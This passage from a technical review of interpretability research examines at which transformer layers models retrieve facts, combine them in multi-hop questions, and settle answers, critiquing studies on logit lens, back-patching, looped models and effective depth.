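Later work supports choosing edit layers by trying them. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (Datta, Liu and Chhabra, 2026) compared the best layer for each fact with a single layer for all facts in GPT-2 XL, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-3-12B. The single layer was usually almost as good. On a set of biographies in GPT-2 XL, it scored 0.83, compared with 0.89 for individually chosen layers and 0.69 for the layer that causal tracing selected. The best layers differed between models but hardly between datasets. Tracing still did better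 than a randomly chosen layer, and it may work well in some models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which studied models that don't write from left to right, found a correlation of 0.98 between tracing and editing in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream.

### Do facts appear only at the last layer?

Gao (2026), in *MechLens*, makes a very different claim about depth: that factual knowledge "crystallizes" abruptly at the final layers. The study applies the logit lens to the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a benchmark that tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. For each question it tracks the first token of the correct answer, $a$, and defines the Factual Emergence Point as

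$$L_{\mathrm{FEP}} = \min\{L : \mathrm{rank}(a,\, W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_L)) \le k\}$$

with $k = 10$, so it is the first layer at which the token is among the ten highest-ranked. The token doesn't have to stay there, as it would for a readout depth. If it never enters the top ten before the last layer, the study assigns it the last layer.

In Qwen2.5-7B, this happened for 702 of the 817 answers, or 85.9%. Across five model families, the share ranged from about 27% to 93%. The last column below, calculated from the other three, gives the average emergence layer of the remaining answers.

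| Model | Layers | Mean emergence layer | Assigned to the last layer | Mean layer of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 27.3 | 85.9% | about 23 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 46.0 | 77.7% | about 39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 29.4 | 71.0% | about 23 |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 26.3 | 27.1% | about 24 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 30.8 | 93.4% | about 14 |
| Gemma-7B | 28 | 27.4 | 89.8% | about 22 |

The answers that the lens detected before the last layer appeared at around 70 to 80% of the depth in most models. In Pythia they appeared at about 43%, but that figure is based on only about 54 answers. The overall averages are higher because they include the answers that the study assigned to the last layer.

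Gao also reports that the emergence layer varies with the kind of knowledge. In Qwen2.5-7B, the mean was 22.1 for questions about logical falsehoods and exactly 28.0 for history, psychology and weather. Gao interprets this as a spectrum from facts the model can compute to facts it has to memorise. In a control task, the model labelled the sentiment of film reviews, and 99.5% of the correct labels appeared before the last layer.

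### Late answers or absent answers?

The measure gives the same value to an answer that enters the top ten at the last layer and to one that never enters it. The results table for Qwen2.5-7B labels this group "final / never". Gao doesn't report how many of the 702 answers are in the top ten at the last layer, a count that would separate the two cases.

Many of the true answers are probably absent from the top ten. These are base models, without instruction tuning, and in the multiple-choice version of the benchmark (MC1) they rank the true answer above all the false ones on only 19 to 22% of the questions. That score doesn't directly measure how many are absent, because a true answer can be in the top ten and still rank below a popular falsehood. It does mean that on most questions the models rank a false answer above the tracked one.

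The test with a stricter threshold supports this. With $k = 1$, the study assigns all 817 answers to the last layer, so no correct first token ranked first at any earlier layer of Qwen2.5-7B. In Pythia-6.9B, Gao finds that 93.4% of answers never reach the top ten before the last layer, whereas the correctly recalled single-token answers in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* reached the top rank about halfway through the same model. That study used the tuned lens and different questions, but much of the difference is probably due to whether the model knew the answer.

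The choice of token may add to the problem. TruthfulQA's answers are often whole sentences, so the first token can be a word like "The" or "No", which carries little of the fact. A model could also begin a correct reply with a different word. If answers about logical falsehoods tend to start with the same few common words, that could explain their lower average even if computing and memorising don't differ. For history, psychology and weather, the average of exactly 28.0 means that no answer appeared earlier, which is what would happen if the model never ranked those tokens highly.

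Gao checked the logit lens against a tuned lens, which put almost the same share of answers, 85.7%, at the last layer. This makes it less likely that the answers were present in a format the logit lens couldn't decode. But the check doesn't distinguish late answers from absent ones, because a lens trained to match the model's final output should also miss any token missing from that output. The tuned lens also had a lower overall mean layer, 25.1, which puts the remaining answers at about layer 8 on average, instead of 23 with the logit lens.

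In another check, removing the final rescaling did not change the results. This was expected because rescaling keeps the tokens in the same order.

The sentiment control has a similar weakness. In Pythia and Gemma, the study assigned every sentiment label to the last layer. Gao reasonably excludes these two models because they can't label sentiment without examples, but their results show that the measure gives 100% when a model can't do the task. The same objection applies to factual questions that a model can't answer. Llama's share was 49.5% for sentiment and 70.4% for facts, a much smaller contrast than Qwen's.

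Even the 0.5% for Qwen doesn't show an early decision. When there are only two labels, both can meet the top-ten threshold long before their order settles, as they did in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*.

In the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, the share of answers assigned to the last layer fell to 37.3%. The rest appeared at about layer 24 on average, much as in the base model. Tuning therefore made many more answers visible without making them appear much earlier, which fits the explanation that many were absent before tuning. A convincing test would keep only the questions the model answers correctly in its own words and track the token that carries the fact.

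### Steering compared with contrasting layers

Gao uses the crystallisation figures to recommend how to make models more truthful. The study tested two methods on all 817 questions. Contrastive activation addition (CAA), a form of steering, takes the average difference between a model's vectors on truthful and untruthful prompts and adds it to the residual stream. DoLa compares the predictions of an early layer with those of the last layer and favours words whose probability rises between them, without changing the vectors.

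| Model | Assigned to the last layer | MC1 without intervention | With DoLa | With CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 27.1% | 20.4% | 22.8% | 27.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.0% | 19.0% | 19.3% | 25.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.9% | 22.2% | 27.8% | 25.6% |

Gao proposes a crystallisation threshold of roughly 80%, with CAA as the better choice below it and DoLa above it. Only one of the three models, Qwen, is above the threshold, and the difference between the methods on Qwen was not significant (reported p = 0.069). CAA's advantage over DoLa is also larger in Llama than in Mistral, although Llama has the higher crystallisation figure, which contradicts the paper's description of the relationship as monotonic across the three models.

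The evidence may be weaker still. A standard test for two independent proportions reproduces the reported p-value of 0.009 for DoLa against no intervention in Qwen. For CAA against DoLa, the same test gives p-values of about 0.3 for Qwen, 0.045 for Mistral and 0.004 for Llama, but the paper reports 0.069, 0.001 and less than 0.001. A test that pairs the results by question could explain the gap, but the paper doesn't describe one. CAA also had an advantage over DoLa, which needs no training on TruthfulQA. CAA's directions came from 256 TruthfulQA pairs and the evaluation used the full benchmark, so some of the test questions probably helped to build the directions.

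In Qwen, CAA had almost no effect when the study steered three or five layers, but it worked with ten. The study chose the layers where truthful and untruthful prompts differed most. In a related comparison of correct and false answers, the five layers that differed most were 23 to 27, at the very end of the model. Steering ten layers may have worked because some of them came earlier, or because ten additions have a greater total strength than five. Only a test with equal total strength could decide between these explanations.

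Scaling activations up or down gained at most two percentage points across 20 variants. Multiplying the output of the final rescaling by 1.2 raised Qwen's MC1 score from 21.8% to 24.4%. This change makes the model more confident without changing which word it ranks first, so the gain can't come from retrieving missing facts.

### Retrieved early, readable late

The disputed figures leave a gap between the early layers where a fact is retrieved and the later layers where the answer becomes readable. In the subject's vector, the fact is mixed with many others. After a model processes "France", the vector at that position may hold the country's capital, language and continent, but it need not rank "Paris" first. For each attention update that had the answer as its top word, Geva and colleagues checked the answer's rank in the subject's vector. The average was about 1,000 out of roughly 50,000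 tokens.

An attention head can close this gap in one step. Let $h_s$ be the subject's vector and $M$ the matrix that the head applies to whatever it reads. The logit lens at the subject computes $W_U h_s$, leaving out the rescaling. If the head attends to the subject with weight $\alpha$, it adds $\alpha M h_s$ at the answer position, and the scores from that update are

$$\alpha\, W_U M h_s$$

The matrix $M$ can map the direction that represents the capital to the direction that scores highly for "Paris". The fact was already available to the head, but not in a form that $W_U$ could decode. *PatchLens* (2026) notes that information a model uses later may never appear as a top-ranked token in the lens.

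After the transfer, the answer still has to overtake other candidates at the answer position, such as "the" or "a". This can take several more layers, and a prompt that contradicts the model's knowledge adds the prompt's answer as another candidate. In every model family that *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) tested with such prompts, the logit lens clearly separated the memorised answer from the one in the prompt only in the second half of the network.

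Several of the studies used Llama-3-8B or Llama-3.1-8B, which both have 32 layers. The studies' prompts and criteria differ, so the layer numbers listed below show only a rough order of events.

| Event | Layer | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring the subject's vector has its largest effect | 4 | *Moir* |
| The subject's vector needs no more processing | about 5 | Hochman and colleagues |
| Patching the answer position carries over the relation | 10 | Agarwal |
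| Patching the answer position carries over the answer | 20 | Agarwal |
| A correct single-token answer first leads under the tuned lens | about 20 | *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* |
| The answer's first token enters the top ten under the logit lens, if it does so before the last layer | about 23 | Gao |

The model has typically retrieved what it needs about the subject by layer 5, but it can still give a different answer. The same vector for "France" could lead to "Paris", "French" or "Europe", depending on the relation. The answer position doesn't reliably determine the output word until around layer 20, so that is the best estimate of where a model of this kind settles its answer for facts like these.

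## How does a model work through two steps in one pass, and what happens when it runs out of layers?

Completing "The capital of France is" takes one lookup. "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" takes two, because the model has to find the state, Texas, before its capital, Austin. Researchers call questions that chain facts like this multi-hop questions and call the intermediate result, here Texas, the bridge entity. A model that writes "Texas" first can read it back as input. If it has to answer immediately, both lookups must happen in one forward pass.

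### Why the second lookup needs later layers

Suppose the MLP in layer 8 turns "Dallas" into "Texas". Layers 1 to 7 have already run and can't run again in the same pass, so the second lookup has to happen in layer 9 or later.

Even with enough layers, a model can contain two facts and still fail to combine them, because it stores facts in the weights of particular layers. Suppose it stores the capital of Texas only in layers 4 to 7. It can complete "The capital of Texas is", because Texas is in the input from the start. But if it doesn't infer Texas until layer 8, those layers have already run, and it needs a second copy of the fact in a later layer or some other route to the answer.

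Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, measured how often a model fails a two-step question when it can do each step separately. On four tasks, such as giving the Spanish word for the opposite of an English one, this failure rate fell from 72% in the Llama 3 model with 1 billion parameters to 39% in the one with 405 billion, but it did not improve between 70 billion and 405 billion.

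### Swapping Texas for California

The Dallas question comes from Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), who studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They trained a substitute for the model's MLPs made of 30 million features, many of which correspond to a recognisable concept, and traced how the features influence each other. On this prompt, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which, together with features for "capital", promoted the output "Austin".

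The researchers then tested this account on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. For the most direct test, they replaced Dallas with Oakland in the prompt and identified the California features. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento".

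So the answer depended on an intermediate state that the prompt never names. Lindsey and colleagues also found a shortcut that led to "Austin" without going through Texas. The swap shows that changing the intermediate state can outweigh this shortcut, but the shortcut may still contribute to the answer. Their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. The example is therefore better evidence that a model can work in two steps than that it usually does.

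### When the second step starts too late

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) looked for the two steps in six older models. They built 82,020 questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. To exclude shortcuts, they dropped any question that a model still answered correctly when they removed the song or the word "performer". For each model, they compared the questions it answered correctly with those it got wrong even though it could recall both facts.

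They located the entities with Patchscopes, a method that uses the model to describe its own internal states. They took the vector at "Imagine" and inserted it into a second prompt, at a placeholder that follows short descriptions of Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung. If the model continued with "John Lennon", they counted the vector as containing the bridge entity.

When Llama 3 8B answered correctly, the bridge entity, such as John Lennon, first appeared at the source entity at layer 8.9 on average, and the final answer first appeared at the last token at layer 13.5. When the model answered incorrectly, the averages were 11.9 and 17.2. This is consistent with a late first step leaving too few useful layers for the second. The bridge entity appeared later on wrong answers in four of the six models, but slightly earlier in Llama 2 13B and Pythia-6.9B.

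Information also seemed to leave the source entity sooner when the model failed, at layer 7.5 instead of 10.2 in Llama 3 8B. The last token might then take information from "Imagine" before that position contains John Lennon, much like the race that Lepori and colleagues described for ambiguous words. However, one of the tests behind this comparison, which blocked attention to the source entity, used different criteria for correct and wrong answers. Biran and colleagues required the block to eliminate a correct answer, but for wrong answers they accepted any change in the text. The looser criterion could by itself produce earlier layers for wrong answers.

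Their main test of the timing explanation is back-patching:

1. Run the model on a question it gets wrong and save the vector at one position after some layer.
2. Run the same question again and insert the saved vector at the same position, but at an earlier layer.
3. Let the model continue from there and check its answer.

If John Lennon appears only at layer 15 but the model stores facts about him in layers 5 to 12, moving the vector from layer 15 back to layer 5 may let those layers use it. The table shows how many wrong answers this fixed.

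| Model | Layers | Wrong answers tested | Fixed by patching the source entity | Fixed by patching the last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 351 | 41% | 42% |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 413 | 32% | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 371 | 39% | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 595 | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 202 | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 372 | 63% | 62% |

These rates are upper limits, because a question counted as fixed if any combination of source and target layer worked. A 32-layer model offers nearly 500 combinations, so some of the successes may be luck. *Auto-Patching* (2025) found that when the two layers were five apart, accuracy peaked with a source layer around 10 to 12.

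In Llama 2 13B, back-patching at the last token worked best from upper layers into lower ones, which fits the idea that the lower layers hold facts the upper ones lack. At the source entity, it worked best when the saved vector came from the lower layers. Biran and colleagues think these source-entity patches give the model another chance at the first step. Back-patching therefore supports the view that the second step sometimes starts too late, but not every corrected answer is evidence for that view. In four of the six models, more than 40% of failures remained whichever position was patched.

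Another study suggests that the second step may start early enough to raise the right answer's score, but too late to make it the highest. In *Back Attention*, Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025) gave Llama 2 7B 568 questions such as "Wolfgang Amadeus Mozart's mother's spouse is". They compared the scores of the right answer (Leopold), the bridge entity (Maria) and Mozart's own spouse (Constanze). The right answer scored highest in 52.3% of cases, the bridge entity in 42.4% and the spouse in 5.3%.

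In the failures, attention draws strongly on the position of "mother" at around layer 28. That position's late vectors already promote "Maria" as an output. The few remaining layers use this information to raise the score of "Leopold", but they raise that of "Maria" more. Yu and colleagues see this as partial support for Biran's explanation. They also built a mechanism that lets lower layers read the states of higher ones, and it improved the accuracy of four models on five reasoning datasets.

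### Answers that skip the middle step

A correct answer doesn't prove that a model made two lookups. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2025), give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in Scarlett Johansson's year of birth. A model may have seen "Scarlett Johansson" and "United States" together so often in training that it never needs the year, or it may guess a common country. They therefore excluded questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in the training data. This filter is stricter than Biran's, which tests only whether the model gives the same answer to a shortened question.

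In the earlier paper *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) found substantial evidence for the first step but only moderate evidence for the second. For some types of relation, the two-step route appeared on more than 80% of prompts. Larger models were better at the first step but not at the second.

Even two-step tasks with the same logical structure can differ in whether the intermediate answer appears. Khandelwal and Pavlick applied the logit lens to Llama 3 3B on questions it answered correctly. When the task was to give the Spanish word for a word's opposite, the English opposite appeared in the middle layers, before the Spanish word. But when the task was to give the birth year of a film's director, the director never appeared. Patchscopes and an intervention gave similar results, which makes it less likely that the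 lens missed the director.

In 82% of cases, the signal for the intermediate result was either very weak or strong, and its strength had little to do with accuracy. Khandelwal and Pavlick found that the model tends to skip the intermediate result when adding one fixed vector to the input's embedding gives a vector close to the answer's output vector. A model that goes from film to year in this way doesn't represent the director internally, so a researcher can't swap in a different one.

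Models may also work on several steps in parallel. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used Patchscopes on questions with up to four steps. With two steps, the bridge entity appeared before the answer, as usual. In Llama 3 8B, it appeared at the subject at layer 4.6 on average, and the answer appeared at the last token at layer 10.1. With four steps, the answer appeared at layer 4.2, before the first bridge entity at layer 5.6. They suggest that the early layers recall many likely entities at once and that attention in later layers selects among them.

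However, an entity that appears at layer 4 may be only one of several candidates, and text decoded from such shallow layers is noisy. The order in Llama still held after the researchers filtered for noise. They also corrupted early vectors to see which ones affected the answer. In the older GPT-J, corrupting the last few tokens did more damage than corrupting the subject, but in Llama it did much less. The early guess therefore seems to influence GPT-J, the weaker model, more.

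Other evidence suggests that larger models do work step by step. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) gave Gemma-2-27B pairs such as "Sydney, Canberra" without naming the country that connects them. The model appeared to infer the country first, using a few attention heads.

Recent models can also answer questions designed to rule out shortcuts. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, asked questions like who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year (1900 + the atomic number of rubidium). Always giving the most common answer would score below 5%. Without writing out their reasoning, GPT-4 answered 9.7% of two-step and 3.9% of three-step questions correctly, while Gemini 3 Pro reached 60% and 34%.

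Part of Gemini's score came from filler added after the question. Adding the numbers from 1 to 300 raised its accuracy from 46% to 60% on two-step questions and from 18% to 34% on three-step questions. Filler gives the model more positions to compute at but no more layers, because information in one pass can only move from lower layers to higher ones, even when it moves between positions. The number of layers therefore can't be the only limit on accuracy for these questions.

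Greenblatt also put tables of the necessary facts in the prompt. When the question and the tables were repeated, Claude Opus 4.5 answered every two- and three-step question correctly and more than 75% of the four-step ones. This fits the idea that the model has trouble retrieving stored facts at the layer where it needs them. It can use attention to look up a fact in a prompt table at any layer, but it can look up a fact stored in an MLP only at that MLP's layer.

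### Training models to combine facts

The model can also retrieve the bridge entity in a form that the second step can't use. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) proposes this as one reason models fail to combine facts they learned separately. A model trained on "Russ's spouse is Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing" learns to produce "Hay" as an output for the first fact and to use it as an input for the second. This training doesn't require the two internal representations of "Hay" to match.

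*Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) tested adding training examples in which the model only had to repeat the bridge entity. These examples teach the model to connect the two versions of that entity, and adding them restored two-step reasoning on new combinations of facts.

A more radical solution is to loop the layers, so that the output of a block of layers becomes the input to the same block. Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, write this as

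$$h^{(r+1)} = f_\theta(h^{(r)})$$

where $f_\theta$ is the whole block and $r$ counts the loops. If layer 2 of the block stores the capital of Texas, the model can use that fact in every loop, including after it has found Texas.

One experiment trained small models on 40,000 invented facts. The training data also contained two-step questions, but 5% of the facts never appeared in them. The experiment then tested whether the models could combine those facts. A four-layer model without loops failed completely, while the same model with two loops answered some of the questions correctly.

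An ordinary eight-layer model, which does as much computation as four layers run twice, also failed, even though the logit lens showed that it had found the bridge entity. Kohli and colleagues explain that nothing in training pushed its deeper layers to store the facts needed for the second step. This is stronger evidence than back-patching gives that a fact's location can block the second step, because the two models had the same total depth and differed in whether they could reuse their layers.

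More loops also allowed longer chains. Kohli and colleagues took models trained on questions with up to 12 steps and let them run for extra loops. A model trained with six loops could then handle 14 steps, and one trained with eight could handle 19. But with too many loops, the right answer's lead over its closest competitor peaked and then shrank, so the model could work out an answer and later lose it.

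Looping alone doesn't ensure that the intermediate result is in a form the next loop can use. *DiscoLoop* (2026) found that the bridge entity is often readable after the first loop, but as a vector that differs from the embedding the next loop would normally receive. Replacing that vector with the clean embedding nearly closed the performance gap between familiar and unfamiliar combinations, without further training.

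OpenAI uses looping in part of GPT-6 Astra, a leading commercial model, according to *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...* (Kahn, 2026). *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* (Subramani, 2026) compares Astra with OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 questions, each asked at least 20 times with no written reasoning. One question requires a model to identify the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in the surname, and name the element with that atomic number. Astra was always right, and Sol was right 30% of the time. When the question described Belgrade only as the last capital on the longest river through Ulm, Astra's accuracy fell to 62% and Sol's to 4%.

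Subramani estimates that Astra can manage four or five steps and Sol two or three, and suspects that looping helps by giving the model repeated access to facts in its early layers. OpenAI attributes the improvement to a more intelligent model, not to looping. Kohli's results make Subramani's explanation plausible, but Astra and Sol probably differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't show whether looping caused the improvement.

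### One question, several boundaries

If a model works through the Dallas question in two steps, different edits should stop working at different depths. For example, a hypothetical 32-layer model might find Texas at the position of "Dallas" in layer 8, copy the state to "is" through attention in layer 16, and look up Austin in layer 22. The table shows when each edit would change this model's answer to "Sacramento", assuming there is no shortcut and each step happens in a single layer.

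| Edit | Works after layers |
|---|---|
| Swap the city, Dallas for Oakland, at "Dallas" | 0–7 |
| Swap the state, Texas for California, at "Dallas" | 8–15 |
| Copy the whole vector at "Dallas" from the Oakland prompt | 0–15 |
| Swap the state at "is" | 16–21 |
| Swap the capital, Austin for Sacramento, at "is" | 22–32 |
| Copy the whole vector at "is" from the Oakland prompt | 16–32 |

The city stops mattering after layer 7, but the answer doesn't exist anywhere in the model until layer 22, so someone who edited only the city would place the boundary far too early. In the last row, copying the vector at "is" gives "Sacramento" from layer 16 on, because layer 22 then looks up the capital of California. The transfer depth is therefore 16, six layers before the model has worked out the answer. For a multi-hop question, the transfer depth may show only when the bridge entity, here California,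 has reached the position being copied.

In real models these changes are likely to be more gradual, and a shortcut straight from Dallas to Austin would alter the pattern. Replacing the city early would still change the answer, but there would be no intermediate step representing the state to swap. In a looped model, each boundary also needs a loop number, because an edit after layer 3 in the first loop leaves far more computation to come than the same edit in the last loop.

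## Does the boundary move with the type or difficulty of the task?

If harder questions take more steps, a model might settle their answers in later layers. It might instead settle all its answers at about the same depth and get hard questions wrong more often. There is evidence for both, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in what researchers measure. Several measure effective depth, the number of layers that do new work on the input rather than adjust an existing prediction.

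### Evidence for a fixed schedule

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, studied the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 families and ran most of their main experiments on Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers. They ran a prompt normally, then ran it again while skipping one layer, so that the vectors passed through it unchanged. For each later layer, they measured the relative change in its update:

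$$\frac{\lVert u_l - \bar{u}_l \rVert}{\lVert u_l \rVert}$$

Here $u_l$ is layer $l$'s update in the normal run, and $\bar{u}_l$ is its update in the run that skips a layer. A value of 0 means that layer $l$ adds the same vector in both runs.

On ten problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths questions, skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed later updates much more than skipping one in the second half. The late layers were still about as important as the early ones for predicting the current token. But when the researchers skipped a layer only at earlier tokens and measured the effect only at later ones, the second half barely mattered, except for the top few layers. They conclude that the second half mostly adjusts the probabilities of the current token and doesn't produce intermediate results for use at later tokens.

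To test whether later steps of a problem use later layers, they erased one token at a time, replacing its vector after a given layer with the average vector for that layer, and measured the change in the answer's probabilities. A model that works through a sum from left to right should still need the last numbers at layers where it has finished with the first ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, all the tokens of an arithmetic prompt mattered until about the middle of the model, and erasing them after that had little effect. The result for a two-hop question was less clear, but erasing tokens in the second half of the model again had little effect.

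These were individual prompts, so Csordás and colleagues also computed a depth score for whole datasets:

$$d = \frac{\sum_l l\, e_l}{\sum_l e_l}$$

where $e_l$ is the influence of layer $l$. In a four-layer model with influences of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the score is 2. If a harder question reversed these influences, the score would be 3. They used 20 problems from each difficulty level of MATH, a set of competition problems, and 20 questions for each number of hops in MQuAKE, a set of multi-hop questions. The score didn't rise with difficulty on either dataset.

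However, the influence $e_l$ in this test counts only effects on later tokens. If a hard question makes a model do extra work at the answer position, in late layers that affect only the next token, the depth score doesn't include that work. The flat score is therefore good evidence that harder questions don't change which layers pass results on to later tokens, but weaker evidence about the depth at which any one token settles.

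*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) compares three datasets on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. In HellaSwag, a model chooses how an everyday passage continues. GSM8K contains grade-school maths problems, and AIME24 contains problems from a high-school mathematics contest. The paper's cosine measure compares the direction of each layer's update with that of the vector it is added to. If that vector is (3, 0), an update of (−1, 1) partly erases it and has a cosine of −0.71, while an update of (1, 1) strengthens it and has a cosine of 0.71. Effective depth is the layer where the average cosine turns from negative to positive. The paper's lens measure is the layer where the KL divergence between the logit lens and the final output falls below half its maximum.

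The table gives both measures for the four instruction-tuned models, in the order HellaSwag, GSM8K, AIME24.

| Model | Layers | Cosine measure | Lens measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 28 | 16, 20, 19 | 21, 22, 23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 28 | 17, 20, 18 | 25, 25, 25 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 48 | 27, 32, 30 | 40, 41, 42 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 64 | 43, 46, 43 | 60, 58, 58 |

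Hu and colleagues conclude that the models don't use more of their depth on harder problems. However, across all 12 models in the study, the cosine depth was never smaller on AIME24 than on HellaSwag, and in seven models it was greater by one to four layers. Difficulty is a poor explanation, because all four models in the table had a greater cosine depth on grade-school problems than on contest problems. The shift may instead reflect a difference between mathematical and everyday text.

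Neither measure tracks a particular answer. The cosine can change sign whether or not an edit at that layer would still change the output. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on HellaSwag, the two measures place the boundary eight layers apart, which is more than either moves between tasks. Hu and colleagues acknowledge "some instability" in their measures. For one 28-layer model, the lens measure gave layer 1 on GSM8K and layer 24 on AIME24.

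The same measures can show a large shift in another model family. *Do Agents Think Deeper?* (Cui and Luo, 2026) applied them to models doing research, coding and spreadsheet tasks over several turns. In Qwen3-30B, the cosine depth stayed at 40 to 42% of the layers on all three. In GLM-4.5-Air, it was 28% for research and 74% for coding and spreadsheets, while the lens measure moved only from 67% to between 70 and 78%. If the cosine stays close to zero over many layers, a slight change in the curve can greatly shift the layer where it crosses zero, so the jump in GLM may exaggerate the difference between the tasks.

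Cui and Luo also found that in later turns, skipping a layer affected more of the layers after it, including deep ones. They attribute this to the task becoming more complex. But the prompt also gets longer with every turn, so the experiment can't separate the effect of complexity from that of length.

### Family stories with two to ten steps

Curth and colleagues designed their family stories to vary the number of steps and little else. Every story ends with a phrase like "Therefore, Juan is Kenneth's", and the answer is one of 14 family words, each a single token. The easiest stories require the model to combine two relations and the hardest require ten, but all use the same kind of plain sentences. They generated 100 stories for each number of steps and applied the logit lens to the last token.

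In most of the smaller models, the lens's accuracy began to rise at the same layer for short and long stories. In Qwen2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4-Reasoning, it began to rise several layers earlier for short stories. This shift is within the later layers, since family words become readable only around two-thirds of the way through these models.

Part of the shift could come from comparing accuracy curves that end at different heights. Suppose a model eventually answers 90% of short stories and 20% of long ones correctly, and a tenth of those correct answers are readable by layer 18 in both cases. Accuracy at layer 18 is then 9% for short stories and 2% for long ones, so the first curve appears to rise sooner. But the total probability of the family words also rose earlier for short stories, and this measure doesn't depend on whether the model is right. So the shift is probably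 real, at least for the layer where the model narrows its prediction to a plausible kind of answer.

An answer can also become readable and then disappear. On ten-step stories, the lens's accuracy in Phi-4-Reasoning reached 50% at intermediate layers but fell to 10% at the last layer, where the top token was often a blank to fill in. Curth and colleagues suspect that the prompt format was wrong for the model. When the correct answer disappears this way, it has no readout depth, because it doesn't remain the top token.

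In longer, harder stories, patching the changed relation word generally lost its effect at an earlier layer, whereas the answer became readable at a later layer in the larger models. Both can be true if a model starts combining relations sooner when there are more of them but still takes longer to finish. Patching may also lose its effect earlier simply because a longer story has more words after the changed one, so more positions can pick up its information.

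The evidence at the answer position is mixed. Patching the last token began to work at an earlier layer in longer stories when the stories originally contained only brothers and sisters, but not when they had more varied relations. Each comparison used at most 30 stories per setting.

Training a model on the task made the shift clearer, but only when the training changed the whole model. Curth and colleagues trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories. When they updated all the weights, answers to long stories became readable at later layers than answers to short ones, especially in the larger models. These models completely lost their general language ability, and their accuracy fell on stories longer than those in training. When the researchers instead used LoRA to make small adjustments to the attention weights alone, the models kept their language ability and coped with longer stories.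 Their answers became readable at about the same depth for every story length.

Both kinds of training increased the number of layers that mixed information between tokens for longer stories, with mixing starting earlier and ending later. A LoRA model can therefore show a shift under patching but not under the lens.

Even within one story, the boundary depended on the content of the edit. Replacing the state for "uncle" with the state for "brother" worked much less often than the reverse. The trained models attended more to words like "uncle", probably because an uncle usually changes the final answer, while a brother or sister often doesn't. So information about the uncle had already spread to other positions, where patching a single token couldn't remove it.

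Csordás and colleagues found something similar in small models trained from scratch on maths problems. In the four examples they examined, later steps of a calculation used deeper layers. The effect was strongest in a design that reuses the same layers, as looped models do. Fine-tuning a pretrained Llama model on the same kind of problem mostly didn't produce the effect. The two groups therefore agree that a transformer can learn to use more layers for harder questions, but disagree mainly about how far models learn this from ordinary pretraining.

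### How averaging can hide a shift

According to Curth and colleagues, Hu's group may have missed the shift because it averaged over many tokens and defined difficulty loosely. Suppose a written solution has 100 tokens, and five of them, the results of calculations, settle six layers later when the problem is harder. The average then moves by only 0.3 layers, too little to show in a table rounded to whole layers. With a single-token answer, the measured shift would be six layers.

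Work on early exit shows how much tokens differ. Early exit saves computation by producing a token from an intermediate layer when a trained lens is confident enough, and running the remaining layers only when it isn't. Kaplan (2026), in *One Size Does Not Fit All*, tested this at layer 14 of 28 in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. For each kind of text, Kaplan set the confidence threshold so that 90% of the early tokens were in the smallest set of tokens that together make up 90% of the full model's probability.

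| Kind of text | Tokens produced at half depth |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic word problems | 96.4% |
| Extracting facts from news passages | 66.9% |
| Customer-service replies | 56.8% |
| Completing Python functions | 29.3% |
| Explanations in English | 21.8% |
| Explanations in Chinese | 7.6% |

Three models that each answered 60 word problems correctly with all their layers answered only 10 to 28 of them correctly with early exit, even though arithmetic needs the least depth of any task by the figures above. Those figures are averages over all tokens, and most of the tokens in a worked solution are easy ones, such as predictable words and copied numbers. If early exit gets only four of a solution's 60 tokens wrong, it matches the full model on 93% of them, but the answer is still wrong if one of the four is the result of the calculation.

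Kaplan's results also support the criticism that difficulty is loosely defined. The English and Chinese prompts asked for explanations of the same 60 topics, yet the share of tokens that could exit early differed by 14 percentage points. HellaSwag and AIME24 differ in vocabulary, format and length as well as difficulty, and these differences could easily hide a shift of a few layers or create the appearance of one.

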